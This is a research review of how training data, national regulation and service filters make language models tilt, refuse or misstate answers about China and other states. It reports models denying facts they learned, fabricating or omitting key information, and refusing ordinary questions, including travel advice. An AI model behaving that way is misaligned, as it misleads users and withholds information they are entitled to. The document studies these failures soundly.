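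GPT-4.1 also answered fewer of the non-numerical questions with search (92.9%) than without it (100%). Gao and colleagues suggest that the pages it retrieved made it less certain. The unanswered questions can't account for the whole 11-point drop in its score, because it left only 7% unanswered.

To compare how models use search results, testers should give every model the same pages. Otherwise, differences in search engines and the models' queries can look like differences in regional knowledge. Testers who want to know which app gives better answers should leave each app's own search on and report that score separately from the score without search.

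## How national media in training data tilt answers about a country

The Chinese government controls much of the Chinese-language news that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models may have learned from, even though it has no authority over how those companies train them. It can publish large amounts of its own material online, free to read and easy to copy, and it can stop other people from publishing criticism. A model trained on Chinese text about the Communist Party therefore learns from more praise and less criticism than it otherwise would.

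The likely result is a tilt, meaning that the text a model learned from makes its answers more favourable to a government. A tilted answer can be free of factual errors. For example, an account of China's legislature can favour the government by listing the legislature's powers but leaving out that it almost always approves what the party leadership proposes. A wrong date for China's entry into the World Trade Organization is a factual error, but it doesn't make the answer more favourable to any government. Most studies of national media and language models have measured tilt without checking whether the answers were factually correct.

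The most thorough evidence comes from *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a *Nature* paper that reports six studies.

### State news in training text

In the first study, Waight and colleagues searched an open collection of web text called CulturaX for state-coordinated news, which the government has scripted or selected. The collection comes from Common Crawl, a vast archive of web pages that many developers use for training, and includes about 189 million documents in Chinese. The researchers compared these with 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and with 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. Two documents counted as a match if they shared enough five-word sequences to suggest copying.

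About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese collection. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of this text.

Waight and colleagues note that there are about 41 times as many matching documents as documents from Chinese Wikipedia. This ratio exaggerates the difference because it counts copies of state news anywhere on the web but counts Wikipedia pages only on Wikipedia's own site. When they searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio was 12 to 1.

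OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training text, so in the second study Waight and colleagues tested whether the companies' models had memorized phrases from state-coordinated news. They took 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of such news, gave five models the first ten words of each, and checked how closely the models reproduced the rest. The models came close for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from other Chinese web pages. The state phrases were no easier to guess, since their opening words had more possible continuations. The models were therefore very probably trained on state-coordinated news, although the test can't show how much.

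Both studies are descriptive. They show that state news is present in training text, but not that it changes a model's answers.

### An experiment with added training text

The third study tested the effect on answers directly and is the only one of the six that varied the training text. Waight and colleagues started with Meta's Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model trained on very little Chinese, and trained three versions of it on up to 64,000 more Chinese documents each. The first version was trained on government-scripted news, the second on other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched for topic, year and length, and the third on ordinary Chinese web pages. They then gave all three the same post-training in English and used GPT-4o to compare the models' answers to 144 questions about China, asked in Chinese, with those of a version without the added Chinese text.

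After retraining on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The other newspaper articles and the web pages also made answers more favourable, but by less. Part of the effect therefore comes from Chinese text in general, and government scripts add to it.

Asked whether China is an autocracy, the version without added text and the version trained on web pages both answered yes, while the version trained on scripted news answered that China is a democratic country. This is a clear tilt, but classifying a government involves some judgement. Asked about local elections, the version trained on web pages made something closer to a factual error. It answered that China has a multi-party electoral system, although no party there may compete with the Communist Party for power. One answer is weak evidence, but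 it illustrates how the text that tilts a model most can differ from the text that causes its errors.

The experiment shows that state news can cause a tilt, but it is a poor guide to how large the tilt is in ChatGPT or Claude. A journal referee objected that commercial models are trained on far larger and more varied collections of text. Waight and colleagues agree that they can't reproduce commercial training, and note that text added late in training, as in this experiment, probably has more influence. The effect shrank when they did the post-training in Chinese. It also appeared in a second model, Llama 3.1 8B.

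### The same political question in Chinese and English

In the experiment, the added news changed answers in Chinese more than answers in English. If commercial models were trained on similar text, their answers should also be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English.

The fourth study tested this by asking GPT-3.5 the same 70 questions about China in both languages. Typical questions were whether Xi Jinping is a dictator and whether the National People's Congress is a "rubber stamp". Nine research assistants read each pair of answers after translation into a single language and chose the one more favourable to China. Without knowing which answer was originally in Chinese, they chose it 75.3% of the time. On 191 questions that weren't about China, they chose it 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance, so GPT-3.5's Chinese answers were not simply more favourable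 to every government.

Waight and colleagues then used judge models to compare four models' answers to a larger set of questions. On China, the answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, while answers about the United States and Britain showed no consistent pattern. These percentages measure how often the answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable, not by how much, so a slight but consistent difference could produce a high figure.

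The fifth study repeated the comparison with questions from real users. It used 822 Chinese prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT models, and 130 questions from the Chinese question-and-answer sites Baidu Zhidao and Zhihu. All mentioned Xi or the Communist Party. The answers were again more favourable in Chinese.

These audits keep the model and the question the same, so they show that changing the prompt language causes the tilt, but not that state media are the reason. People who write in Chinese may be more positive about China than people who write in English even without government direction, and a company's post-training may work differently in the two languages. The argument that state media contribute to the tilt relies on both the audits and the experiment, in which scripted news had a larger effect than ordinary Chinese text.

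None of the questions had an answer key, so the more favourable answer in a pair could be less accurate than the other, equally accurate or more accurate.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study looked for the same pattern outside China. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries, including Vietnam, Poland and Sweden, that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, so each country's media probably supply much of the text in that language. Four OpenAI and Anthropic models answered roughly 134 questions on each country's politics, in English and in the national language, and judge models chose the more favourable of the two answers to each question.

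The less press freedom a country had on the Reporters Without Borders index, the more favourable models' answers about its government were in its own language compared with English. In the countries with the freest press, answers were similar in both languages or slightly less favourable in the national language. Differences were much smaller on questions about individual leaders, especially for the Claude models, which tend to avoid judging politicians.

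The result is a correlation. Turkmenistan and Sweden differ in many ways besides press freedom, such as how much text exists in each language and who writes it. Waight and colleagues also cite research suggesting that competition between news outlets creates demand for negative news, so part of the pattern may come from harsher coverage in countries with a free press.

The models in the *Nature* paper are now old, but the same researchers report that the pattern also appears in GPT-5.5 across 38 countries in *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* (2026), an article for the political science site Good Authority. They say they have no evidence that governments were deliberately trying to influence language models.

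### Adding the developer's country

Nearly all the commercial models in these audits are American, so the audits are weak evidence of how a developer's country affects a model's answers. In an additional test, Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o and found DeepSeek more favourable to China on 99% of prompts, in both English and Chinese. Training text could contribute to this difference, but so could post-training under Chinese rules.

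Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) found weaker favouritism in *Do language models favor their home countries?* In March 2025, they had GPT-4o, DeepSeek, xAI's Grok and the French model Mistral rate six world leaders and several countries from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable). DeepSeek rated Xi higher than the other models did, particularly in simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. But it rated French president Emmanuel Macron higher still, and it placed Xi slightly below neutral on human rights. It rated Taiwan and Japan highest among the countries in the survey. Mistral was no more favourable to Macron than the other models were, and the American models rated Donald Trump negatively.

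Chang and colleagues also tested whether favouritism leads models to accept falsehoods, using one flattering and one hostile false claim about each leader. The flattering claim about Xi was that Vladimir Putin had knelt before him in Moscow, and the hostile one was that Xi was under house arrest during a military coup. The researchers assigned DeepSeek and GPT-4o an opinion of the leader from 1 to 5, then asked how much they agreed with each claim. Both models agreed more with flattering falsehoods when the assigned opinion was higher.

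This test shows what models do when told to admire a leader, not whether DeepSeek's own opinion of Xi makes it more likely than other models to accept false praise of him. DeepSeek rejected the coup story to about the same degree whatever opinion it was assigned. Chang and colleagues attribute this to restrictions imposed by the developer, but rejecting the story is also the correct answer.

*Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) is the study that most clearly separates the effect of a model's origin from the effect of language. It uses 30 issues about China from American news and 30 about the United States from Chinese news. Two American and two Chinese models wrote letters, reports, stories and other texts about every issue in English and Chinese, producing 36,000 texts per model. A judge model classified each text as positive, neutral or negative about the issue.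 Between 43% and 67% of the texts were neutral, depending on the model, language and country. The table gives the percentage of positive texts minus the percentage of negative ones, calculated from the published results.

| Model | Developer origin | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | United States | −22.2 | +13.4 | +11.6 | +19.0 |
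| Llama 3.3 70B | United States | −27.8 | −10.6 | +3.1 | +8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | −18.0 | +23.2 | −5.5 | −13.6 |
| Qwen3 | China | −14.3 | +28.2 | −5.8 | −16.1 |

On issues concerning China, every model was more positive in Chinese than in English, by 17 to 43 points. The models' country of origin mattered less. On average, the Chinese models were 9 points more positive than the American ones in English and 24 points more positive in Chinese.

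On issues concerning the United States, a model's country of origin mattered more than language. The American models were 13 points more positive than the Chinese ones in English and 28 points in Chinese. Across all 60 issues, Lim and Röttger find that language had a slightly larger effect than origin (0.066 against 0.056, on a scale where zero means no difference). They call their findings on origin purely descriptive because they can't separate the effect of pretraining text from that of post-training or other differences between developers.

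Lim and Röttger measured the position each text took, not whether its statements were true. *Monitoring Historical Cultural Hacking in Large Language Models* (Celli and Samal, 2025), a small workshop paper, counted errors. Three Chinese and three American models produced tables of the states that existed in five countries between 1600 and 2000. The Chinese models made 24 errors, such as dating the Qing dynasty to 1600, and the American models made 5. But 21 of the 24 came from one small model, Yi-1.5, while DeepSeek-R1 made none. One of the American models was a modified version of DeepSeek-R1, which is Chinese. The difference therefore reflects one weak model more than the models' countries of origin.

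### Slants in English-language sources

One objection to this research is that English-language sources have national slants too. If answers about China are more favourable in Chinese than in English, the Chinese answers may be too favourable, the English ones too harsh, or both. Comparing the two languages can't show which of these is true.

To check whether English was responsible for their result on press freedom, Waight and colleagues repeated part of the study with Spanish and then Chinese as the comparison language. The pattern remained, except for Claude 3 Sonnet in the comparison with Chinese. A slant in English therefore can't explain the pattern across countries. However, they compared the Chinese answers about China only with English ones.

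Lim and Röttger's results offer some support for the objection. In English, even the two Chinese models wrote more negative than positive texts about issues concerning China, perhaps because they learned from critical English-language coverage. Chang and colleagues give a similar explanation for DeepSeek's modest rating of Xi on human rights. But the balance of negative and positive texts also depends on which issues are chosen. The China issues came from American news and include cyber-espionage and the treatment of Uyghurs, and a negative text about these may be accurate.

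The evidence that English favours the United States is mixed. Lim and Röttger conclude that it does, but in their overall figures this holds only for the Chinese models. GPT-4o mini and Llama were more positive on US issues in Chinese than in English. This may be because some of these issues are really about China, such as the role of giant pandas in diplomacy, so a positive text about them isn't necessarily favourable to the United States.

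Better evidence of an American influence comes from a test in the supplement to the *Nature* paper, whose questions, unlike the political ones, have right and wrong answers. Waight and colleagues collected 1,128 official recommendations on the age at which children in 59 countries should receive each vaccine dose. They then asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, in each country's main language, for these ages.

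The models gave the American age for a dose most often, whatever the language. Where a country's official recommendation differed from the American one, they gave the American age between 51% (Opus) and 69% (GPT-4) of the time. The prompts didn't name a country, so some of these errors are understandable when several countries share a language. But GPT-4o did badly even when almost all of a language's speakers lived in one country. For a country with 98% of its language's speakers, Waight and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o gave the correct local age for only about 17% of the doses whose recommended age differed from the American one.

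These errors probably come from the large amount of American health information in training text, not from any intent to mislead. Official text from other countries seems to have made the answers more accurate. For a country with only 60% of its language's speakers, GPT-4o's estimated accuracy was 8%, about half its accuracy for countries with a larger share, perhaps because the country's health ministry had written less of the text in that language.

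## Accuracy on subjects the Chinese state restricts

State media can bias any model trained on their text, wherever its developer is based. The Chinese government has more direct control over companies in China, because it can order them to keep certain answers out of their chatbots. Chinese models refuse far more questions about the subjects the government restricts than foreign models do, and some also give more false or incomplete answers.

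### What the rules require

The main rules are the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover companies that use AI to generate text, images or other content for the public in mainland China. They exempt research and any model not offered to the public there.

Article 4 requires these companies to uphold "Core Socialist Values". It bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, as well as obscenity and "fake and harmful information". It also requires companies to make their answers more accurate and reliable. These duties can conflict, and the Measures don't specify which takes priority. For example, an accurate account of Liu Xiaobo includes the fact that China imprisoned him, which an official could easily see as harming the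 nation's image.

Services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. By the end of February 2026, 796 services had completed the filing, according to Digital Policy Alert. Officials can also inspect a company and ask where its training data came from. A company that finds illegal content in its service's output must stop it, retrain the model and report it. Penalties range from a warning to suspension of the service, and serious cases can lead to prosecution.

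Officials also test the models' answers. Euronews (2024), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that the regulator was questioning companies' models about political topics and Xi Jinping. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, quote the regulator's account of a 2025 enforcement campaign. The regulator said that BaiChuan had stopped using "questionable data sources" and that the company 360 had become better at blocking politically sensitive content.

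*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, sets numerical thresholds for these duties. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek helped draft it. The assessor asks a model at least 300 questions that it should refuse and at least 300 that it should answer. To pass, the model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and at most 5% of the second. The second set must cover subjects such as China's political system, culture, geography and history.

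The standard therefore calls for much the same behavior that researchers have found in Chinese models, which answer ordinary questions about China and refuse restricted ones. But it doesn't list the questions, so outsiders can't tell which set would include a neutral question about Liu Xiaobo. The test on the second set also counts only refusals, so a reply about Tiananmen Square that described the buildings and left out what happened there in 1989 would count as an answer.

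### Nine models and 145 questions

The most detailed test of restricted subjects is the one by Pan and Xu, two political scientists, which appeared in the journal *PNAS Nexus* in February 2026. They wrote 145 questions in June 2023, drawing on three records of what the Chinese government suppresses or would rather people didn't discuss:

- 74 came from Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually before it blocked the whole site in 2015
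- 57 came from Human Rights Watch reports on China from 2015 to 2022
- 14 came from earlier research on events that censors removed from Chinese social media

Every question uses the same neutral wording, "Please tell me about", followed by a subject such as the lawyer Pu Zhiqiang, the mass detentions in Xinjiang or the 2011 protests in the village of Wukan. Pan and Xu asked each model all the questions in 100 separate conversations, but managed fewer with Baidu's Ernie Bot. They repeated this at different settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are.

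The main measures were refusal and complete inaccuracy. A reply counts as a refusal if it has fewer than 100 characters and contains a phrase such as "sorry", "I cannot" or "I do not know", so a short, honest admission of ignorance also counts. A reply is completely inaccurate if it lacks the key parts of the correct answer. For the reporter Gao Yu, those parts are that she is a journalist and that she was arrested. Some replies classed as inaccurate may therefore contain no false statements.

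The table gives percentages for questions in Chinese, averaged over the temperature settings. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Model | Developer origin | Refused | Completely inaccurate | Neither | Inaccurate, as a share of replies that answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (2023) | China | 60 | 8 | 31 | 21 |
| DeepSeek (2025) | China | 36 | 22 | 41 | 35 |
| Ernie Bot (2023) | China | 32 | 18 | 50 | 26 |
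| ChatGLM (2023) | China | 10 | 9 | 81 | 10 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | United States | 2 | 10 | 88 | 11 |
| GPT-4o (2025) | United States | 0 | 8 | 92 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | United States | 0 | 7 | 93 | 7 |

Two versions of Meta's Llama 2 refused 1.3% and 2.8% of the time. Pan and Xu did not score the models' accuracy, because the models sometimes replied in English and translation could have introduced errors.

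The last column assumes that the published inaccuracy rate is a share of all replies, including refusals. Pan and Xu don't say so in the paper, but their supplement suggests it. Their statistical analysis includes an inaccuracy rate for each model in the table on every question. BaiChuan refused so often that it very likely refused some questions in all 100 conversations, and those questions would have no rate if refusals were excluded. Refusals also can't count as inaccurate, because BaiChuan's rate would then be at least 60%.

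BaiChuan's inaccuracy rate of 8% is about the same as GPT-4o's, but BaiChuan left most questions unanswered. About one in five of the answers it did give was completely inaccurate.

DeepSeek did badly on both measures. Only about 41% of its replies answered the question without being completely inaccurate, compared with 92% for GPT-4o. If the published inaccuracy rate covers only replies that answer the question, DeepSeek's figure rises to about 50%, still far below GPT-4o's. The marking agreed with human judgements 83% of the time, so the small differences in inaccuracy among BaiChuan, ChatGLM and the American models mean little. The higher inaccuracy rates for DeepSeek and Ernie Bot are much less likely to be due to marking errors.

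Refusals were most common on questions about democratic movements, including the Tiananmen protests, and ethnic issues, such as the treatment of Uyghurs and Tibetans. They were rare on questions about China's leaders or historical events such as the Cultural Revolution. A test of "sensitive" Chinese history that mostly covered Mao-era disasters would therefore produce few refusals.

Suppression can also affect nonpolitical questions. Pan and Xu report that DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

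### Refutation, avoidance and fabrication

Pan and Xu divide the completely inaccurate replies into three types. In one type, refutation, the model disputes the question. When asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China indicated he was one, and added that everyone should obey the law and safeguard social stability.

Avoidance means that the model replies but leaves out the main facts. When asked about internet censorship in China, one model answered that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law and creates a "clean space" for the public. The answer didn't mention blocked sites or the Great Firewall, the system that blocks them. A reader who knew nothing about the subject could easily take this for a complete answer.

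Fabrication means the model invents an answer. Asked about "the Nobel Peace Prize winner Liu Xiaobo", one model described him as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

The last example is weak evidence of deliberate falsehood, because models often invent biographies of people they know little about. Pan and Xu acknowledge that some inaccurate replies may be errors of this kind. GPT-4, which doesn't have to follow Chinese rules, was completely inaccurate about 10% of the time. But training can also make a model state falsehoods about facts it has learned, as Casademunt and colleagues found with Qwen3. Pan and Xu don't report how common each of their three types is, so it is unclear how much of DeepSeek's 22% is invention and how much is omission.

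Reply length is a rough indicator of avoidance. With refusals excluded, DeepSeek's replies averaged about 590 characters on the 30 least sensitive questions and 405 on the full set, a drop of 31%, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. DeepSeek therefore wrote less about restricted subjects even when it answered, although a shorter reply doesn't necessarily omit anything important.

### Is regulation the cause?

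Chinese models could do worse on these questions for reasons other than the rules. One possibility is that their developers trained them on Chinese text from which censors had already removed the facts. If so, models should refuse more often in Chinese than in English, and they did. But for each model the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models, so the language of the text can't be the whole explanation. (Ernie Bot is missing from this comparison because Pan and Xu tested it only in Chinese.)

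Some questions are worded more bluntly in English than in Chinese, which complicates the comparison between the languages. One asks about the "June Fourth Incident" in Chinese and the "1989 Tiananmen Square protests and massacre" in English. Another asks about the "three years of difficulty" in Chinese and the "Great Chinese Famine" in English. If the blunter wording made models more likely to refuse in English, the true effect of language is larger than Pan and Xu found.

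A general tendency to refuse, whether because Chinese models were weaker or because their developers were more cautious, can't explain most of the gap in refusals between Chinese and American models. Pan and Xu compared the models on 30 of the 145 questions, on subjects that people in China can discuss or on which the official account is well known, including Xi Jinping, the 1911 Revolution and George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The gap was much smaller on these questions.

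However, the 30 questions are also about more famous subjects than the other 115, which include a protest in a village near Xiamen in 2013. A model might fail to answer a question about that protest because its training data didn't cover it. Missing training data is a much poorer explanation for the refusals about democratic movements, since this group includes one of the best-known events in modern Chinese history.

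The timing of the rules also suggests that they may have increased refusals. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study released before the Interim Measures took effect, refused 10% of the time, compared with 32% to 60% for the three later ones. The American models' refusal rates changed little over the same period. But ChatGLM is only one model, and Pan and Xu note that its academic origins could also explain its lower refusal rate.

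Pan and Xu seem right to conclude that regulation may be an important factor, and to caution that their study doesn't establish a causal link. There is strong evidence that Chinese models treated restricted subjects differently from other subjects, and the most plausible reason is that companies were trying to comply with the rules. The evidence on how much of the gap the rules caused is much weaker, because the study doesn't observe the same model with and without them.

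All nine models are now old, so the percentages aren't a reliable guide to current models. Seven of the models date from 2023, as do the questions, and the developers of DeepSeek and GPT-4o have since replaced the versions tested. Pan and Xu also accessed the models through programming interfaces, so their results may not reflect some of the filtering in consumer apps.

### Political figures from around the world

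All of Pan and Xu's questions concern China, so they can't show whether models from other countries also refuse questions about their own countries' politics. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) offers a broader comparison, based on 156,486 replies from 14 models, including three from China and two from Russia. Each request was "Tell me about" followed by the name of one of 2,371 political figures, and the requests were in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish.

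Only 3.3% of the replies were refusals, far fewer than Pan and Xu found for most Chinese models. This is unsurprising, since most of the figures aren't politically sensitive in China. The pattern across countries is more informative:

- DeepSeek and Qwen refused more often when the figure was born in China.
- Russia's GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often about figures born in Russia, and had very high refusal rates in Russian.
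- Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often about figures from the United States and other developed countries.
- Baidu's model, which Noels and colleagues list under the app name Wenxiaoyan, rarely refused questions about Chinese figures.

Chinese models are therefore not the only ones that refuse questions about politicians from their developer's own region. Users go without the information in either case, but the reasons may be quite different, since Google's filters could block a question about an American politician even if no government had restricted the subject.

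Some of these refusals are also harmless. When asked about Michael Collins, Gemini replied that the name could refer to the Irish revolutionary or the American astronaut, and the judge model marked this reply as a refusal.

Noels and colleagues discard any reply that doesn't broadly match the person's Wikipedia page, because they think a company is unlikely to make its model hallucinate on purpose. This removed 8.8% of the replies. A reply describing Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist would therefore be left out of their results, whereas Pan and Xu would count it as completely inaccurate.

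Noels and colleagues measured omission by using a judge model to record the conduct each description attributed to a person, such as responsibility for war crimes or support for human rights. The researchers counted an omission when at least 80% of the models that described the person included a detail and another model didn't. Wenxiaoyan, YandexGPT and Anthropic's Claude tended to omit the most, perhaps partly because their replies were shorter on average.

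This method works poorly for China. In English, the models agreed on crimes often enough to define an omission for only 9 of the 57 figures born there, so a single figure changes a model's score by 11 points. The 80% rule can also hide the omissions that matter most here. If all three Chinese models describe a person and leave out the same crime, at most 11 of the 14 models (79%) can mention it, so the method records no omission. Noels and colleagues warn that their mostly Western panel might instead overstate omissions by other models. A list of expected facts written in advance would avoid both errors.

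### False claims that favour China

NewsGuard, an American company that tracks false claims in the news, runs a test closer to everyday use. Its staff ask chatbots about claims that Chinese state media or pro-China accounts have spread. The "failure rate" is the share of replies that repeat the claim or give no answer.

The first audit, *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit* (Lin and Sadeghi, 2025), tested five Chinese chatbots on ten claims, such as that Taiwan had revoked the citizenship of a pro-China singer. It tested ten Western chatbots on only two of those claims, so it can't be used to compare the two groups' failure rates.

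Lin and Blachez (2026) provide a better comparison in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*. They report that seven Chinese chatbots failed 53% of the time and ten Western ones 24%, and they attribute the gap mainly to refusals. Antipov (2026) gives the share of non-answers in *Пользуетесь DeepSeek вместо ChatGPT?*, a Russian news report on the audit, and the other figures can be calculated from that share.

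| Audit | Chatbots | Language | Repeated the claim | Gave no answer | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 5 Chinese | English | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| July 2025 | 5 Chinese | Mandarin | 42 | 25 | 33 |
| August 2026 | 7 Chinese | English | 29 | 24 | 47 |
| August 2026 | 10 Western | English | 23.5 | 0.5 | 76 |

In the 2026 audit, non-answers account for 23.5 points of the 29-point gap in failure rates between Chinese and Western chatbots. The Chinese chatbots repeated false claims only 5.5 points more often, a difference that could easily be chance. Antipov reports that MiniMax debunked 85% of the claims, which is 17 replies out of 20 but not a whole number out of 30, so the main figures seem to cover about 20 replies per chatbot. The other ten prompts for each chatbot imitate someone trying to produce propaganda. On those, the Chinese chatbots supplied false information 51% of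 the time and the Western ones 42%.

Excluding non-answers makes the comparison worse for the Chinese chatbots. About 38% of their remaining replies repeated the false claim, compared with 24% for the Western chatbots. The Chinese chatbots had also avoided many of the harder questions, since 88% of their non-answers concerned Taiwan. In the July 2026 audit that supplied the Western results, chatbots repeated false claims about Taiwan 35% of the time and about the West 20% of the time (Lin and Blachez, 2026, *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*).

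On ordinary prompts in that audit, DeepSeek repeated false claims in 6 of 20 English replies (30%) and 10 of 20 Mandarin replies (50%). Its average of 40% was the worst of the 11 chatbots, but France's Mistral and the American service You.com both averaged 38%.

These audits are a useful warning to people who use chatbots to follow the news, but they are a poor measure of what models know about China. Each tests only ten claims, all false, so a chatbot that rejected everything would get a perfect score. The chatbots also search the web. According to Antipov, Chinese chatbots cited Chinese state media in 38% of cases and Western ones in 16%, so some of the errors probably come from the pages they found. Because the claims and chatbots changed between audits, the fall in the Chinese chatbots' failure rate from 60% to 53% isn't evidence of improvement.

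Chinese chatbots also differed widely from one another. MiniMax answered every question and debunked more claims than the average Western chatbot, while Baidu's Ernie repeated false claims 60% of the time, although both companies operate under the same Chinese rules.

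## Where political filtering happens and how it varies between models

Baidu's and MiniMax's chatbots may have differed so much in NewsGuard's audit because companies can comply with the rules in different ways. A company can train the model to avoid a subject, add a filter around the model, or do both. A downloaded model keeps its training but doesn't include the filter, so whether a Chinese model censors an answer can depend on how the tester accesses it.

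### Five places where an answer can change

| Place | What happens there | Typical sign from outside | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | The model learns an official account, or never learns the fact | A tilted or wrong answer, which may change with the prompt language | Everyone who uses the model |
| Post-training | The developer trains the model to refuse a subject or give the official account | The same refusal or official wording wherever the model runs | Everyone who uses the model |
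| Service instructions | The service adds text that the user doesn't see, such as rules about subjects and tone | The same model answers differently under different instructions | Users of that service |
| Service filter | Separate software blocks the question or the answer | An error message, a blank reply or an answer that vanishes | Users of that service |
| Search results | The service gives the model web pages to read | The answer repeats those pages and changes when search is off | Users who have search on |

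These signs overlap, and a tester who sees only finished answers can rarely separate the effects of training text from those of post-training. But when a model denies a fact in some conversations and states it correctly in others, as Qwen3 did in the study by Casademunt and colleagues, a gap in the training text can't explain the denials.

Even a short instruction from the service can change a model's answer. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, a study for the testing company Vals AI, Ozerov (2026) told models they were working inside a company in a particular country. Some gave answers more favourable to China when told the company was in mainland China than when told it was in the United States. An app with hidden instructions can therefore answer differently from the bare model even if the app has no filter.

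### What five Chinese apps block

The most detailed evidence on service filters comes from *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026). In March 2025, the researchers asked five Chinese chat apps 80 potentially sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, five times each. They also recorded the data sent between the browser and the company's server, which showed when each block occurred.

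An app can block a question before the model sees it, after a web search, or while the model is answering. When researchers asked Qwen's app "Who is the leader of China?", the model named Xi Jinping, but the app then replaced the answer with a warning about inappropriate content. A tester who saw only the screen might have concluded that the model had refused.

Other apps make the filter harder to recognise. DeepSeek's app can block a question without warning, so the reply looks like a refusal written by the model. Baidu's app sometimes shows only the first word or two of an answer.

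| App | Questions blocked at least once in English (of 80) | In simplified Chinese (of 80) | Where most blocks occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 59 | 61 | Answer |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | Answer |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | Answer |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | Question |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | Question |

Ablove and colleagues counted only blocks by the service, so a reply in which the model itself refused or gave the official account would not appear in their table. Doubao's low figures therefore don't mean that it answered frankly.

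Testing in Chinese does not always produce more blocking. Qwen's app blocked two of the three questions about disputed sovereignty when the researchers asked them in English, but usually answered both when they asked in Chinese.

One run per question is not enough to measure these filters. Four of the apps blocked the same questions at the input stage in all five runs, but blocks on answers were inconsistent. In 349 cases, an app blocked its answer to a question at least once, but it did so in all five runs in only 29 of them. This is probably because a model words its answer differently each time, and the filter reacts to the wording.

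Among questions that DeepSeek's app did not block at once, the app also gave an unblocked reply far less often after a completed search (22%) than when it skipped the search (88%). The retrieved pages may have contained names or events that set off the filter. But the app chose when to search and may have done so more often on sensitive subjects, so the search may not have caused the whole difference.

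People outside China can encounter these restrictions too. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three Chinese chatbots, including Baidu's and Qwen, conducted in simplified Chinese with each account's location set to New York. All three still kept strictly to the Chinese government's official narratives.

### The app, the paid interface and the downloaded model

Most developers offer a model through at least an app and a paid interface (an API) that other companies' software uses to send it questions. People can also download open-weight models. The app can include all five influences in the table. The API may leave out the app's instructions and search but keep a filter. A downloaded model comes without the instructions, search or filter.

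A filter on the paid interface can affect work unrelated to politics. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), eight models from Chinese providers made 23,736 attempts to answer questions about company documents. Content filters caused 18 refusals (0.08% of attempts), mostly because the text supplied with the question mentioned Chinese political leaders. No model from elsewhere refused any question.

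The same paper warns against reporting a model's refusal rate without saying how the model was accessed. It gives the example of Kimi K2.6, which can show no refusals through an intermediary even though its developer's own interface may filter the same questions.

Studies also differ in how they treat blocked requests. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* counts them as refusals. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), a study of how models handle sensitive subjects, treats several Qwen models as unusable through the paid interface because they returned too many errors. Dropping such models is understandable, but it can remove the most heavily filtered services from a comparison. Testers should report blocked requests separately from refusals by the model.

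Developers differ in how much they rely on the service for political filtering. In an early test, ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* found that Baichuan and Alibaba's Qianwen gave different answers on Chinese platforms than on Hugging Face, an American site that hosts open models. DeepSeek followed the party line on both.

### Do downloaded Chinese models censor?

In *Where Censorship Lives On Chinese Open Weight AI Models*, Reddy (2026) argues that the restrictions are probably entirely outside the model. Writing for Takshashila, an Indian policy institute, Reddy asked three questions in English of GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). In Z.ai's own app, asking whether 4 June 1989 was a massacre produced a blank reply, "Is Taiwan a country?" produced a security warning, and a request for criticism of China's leaders produced state messaging.

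Reddy then sent the same questions through OpenRouter, which passes requests to companies that host models, in this case companies outside China. GLM answered all three at length. It described the 1989 killings as a massacre, listed estimates of the death toll and criticised China's leadership over Xinjiang and Hong Kong.

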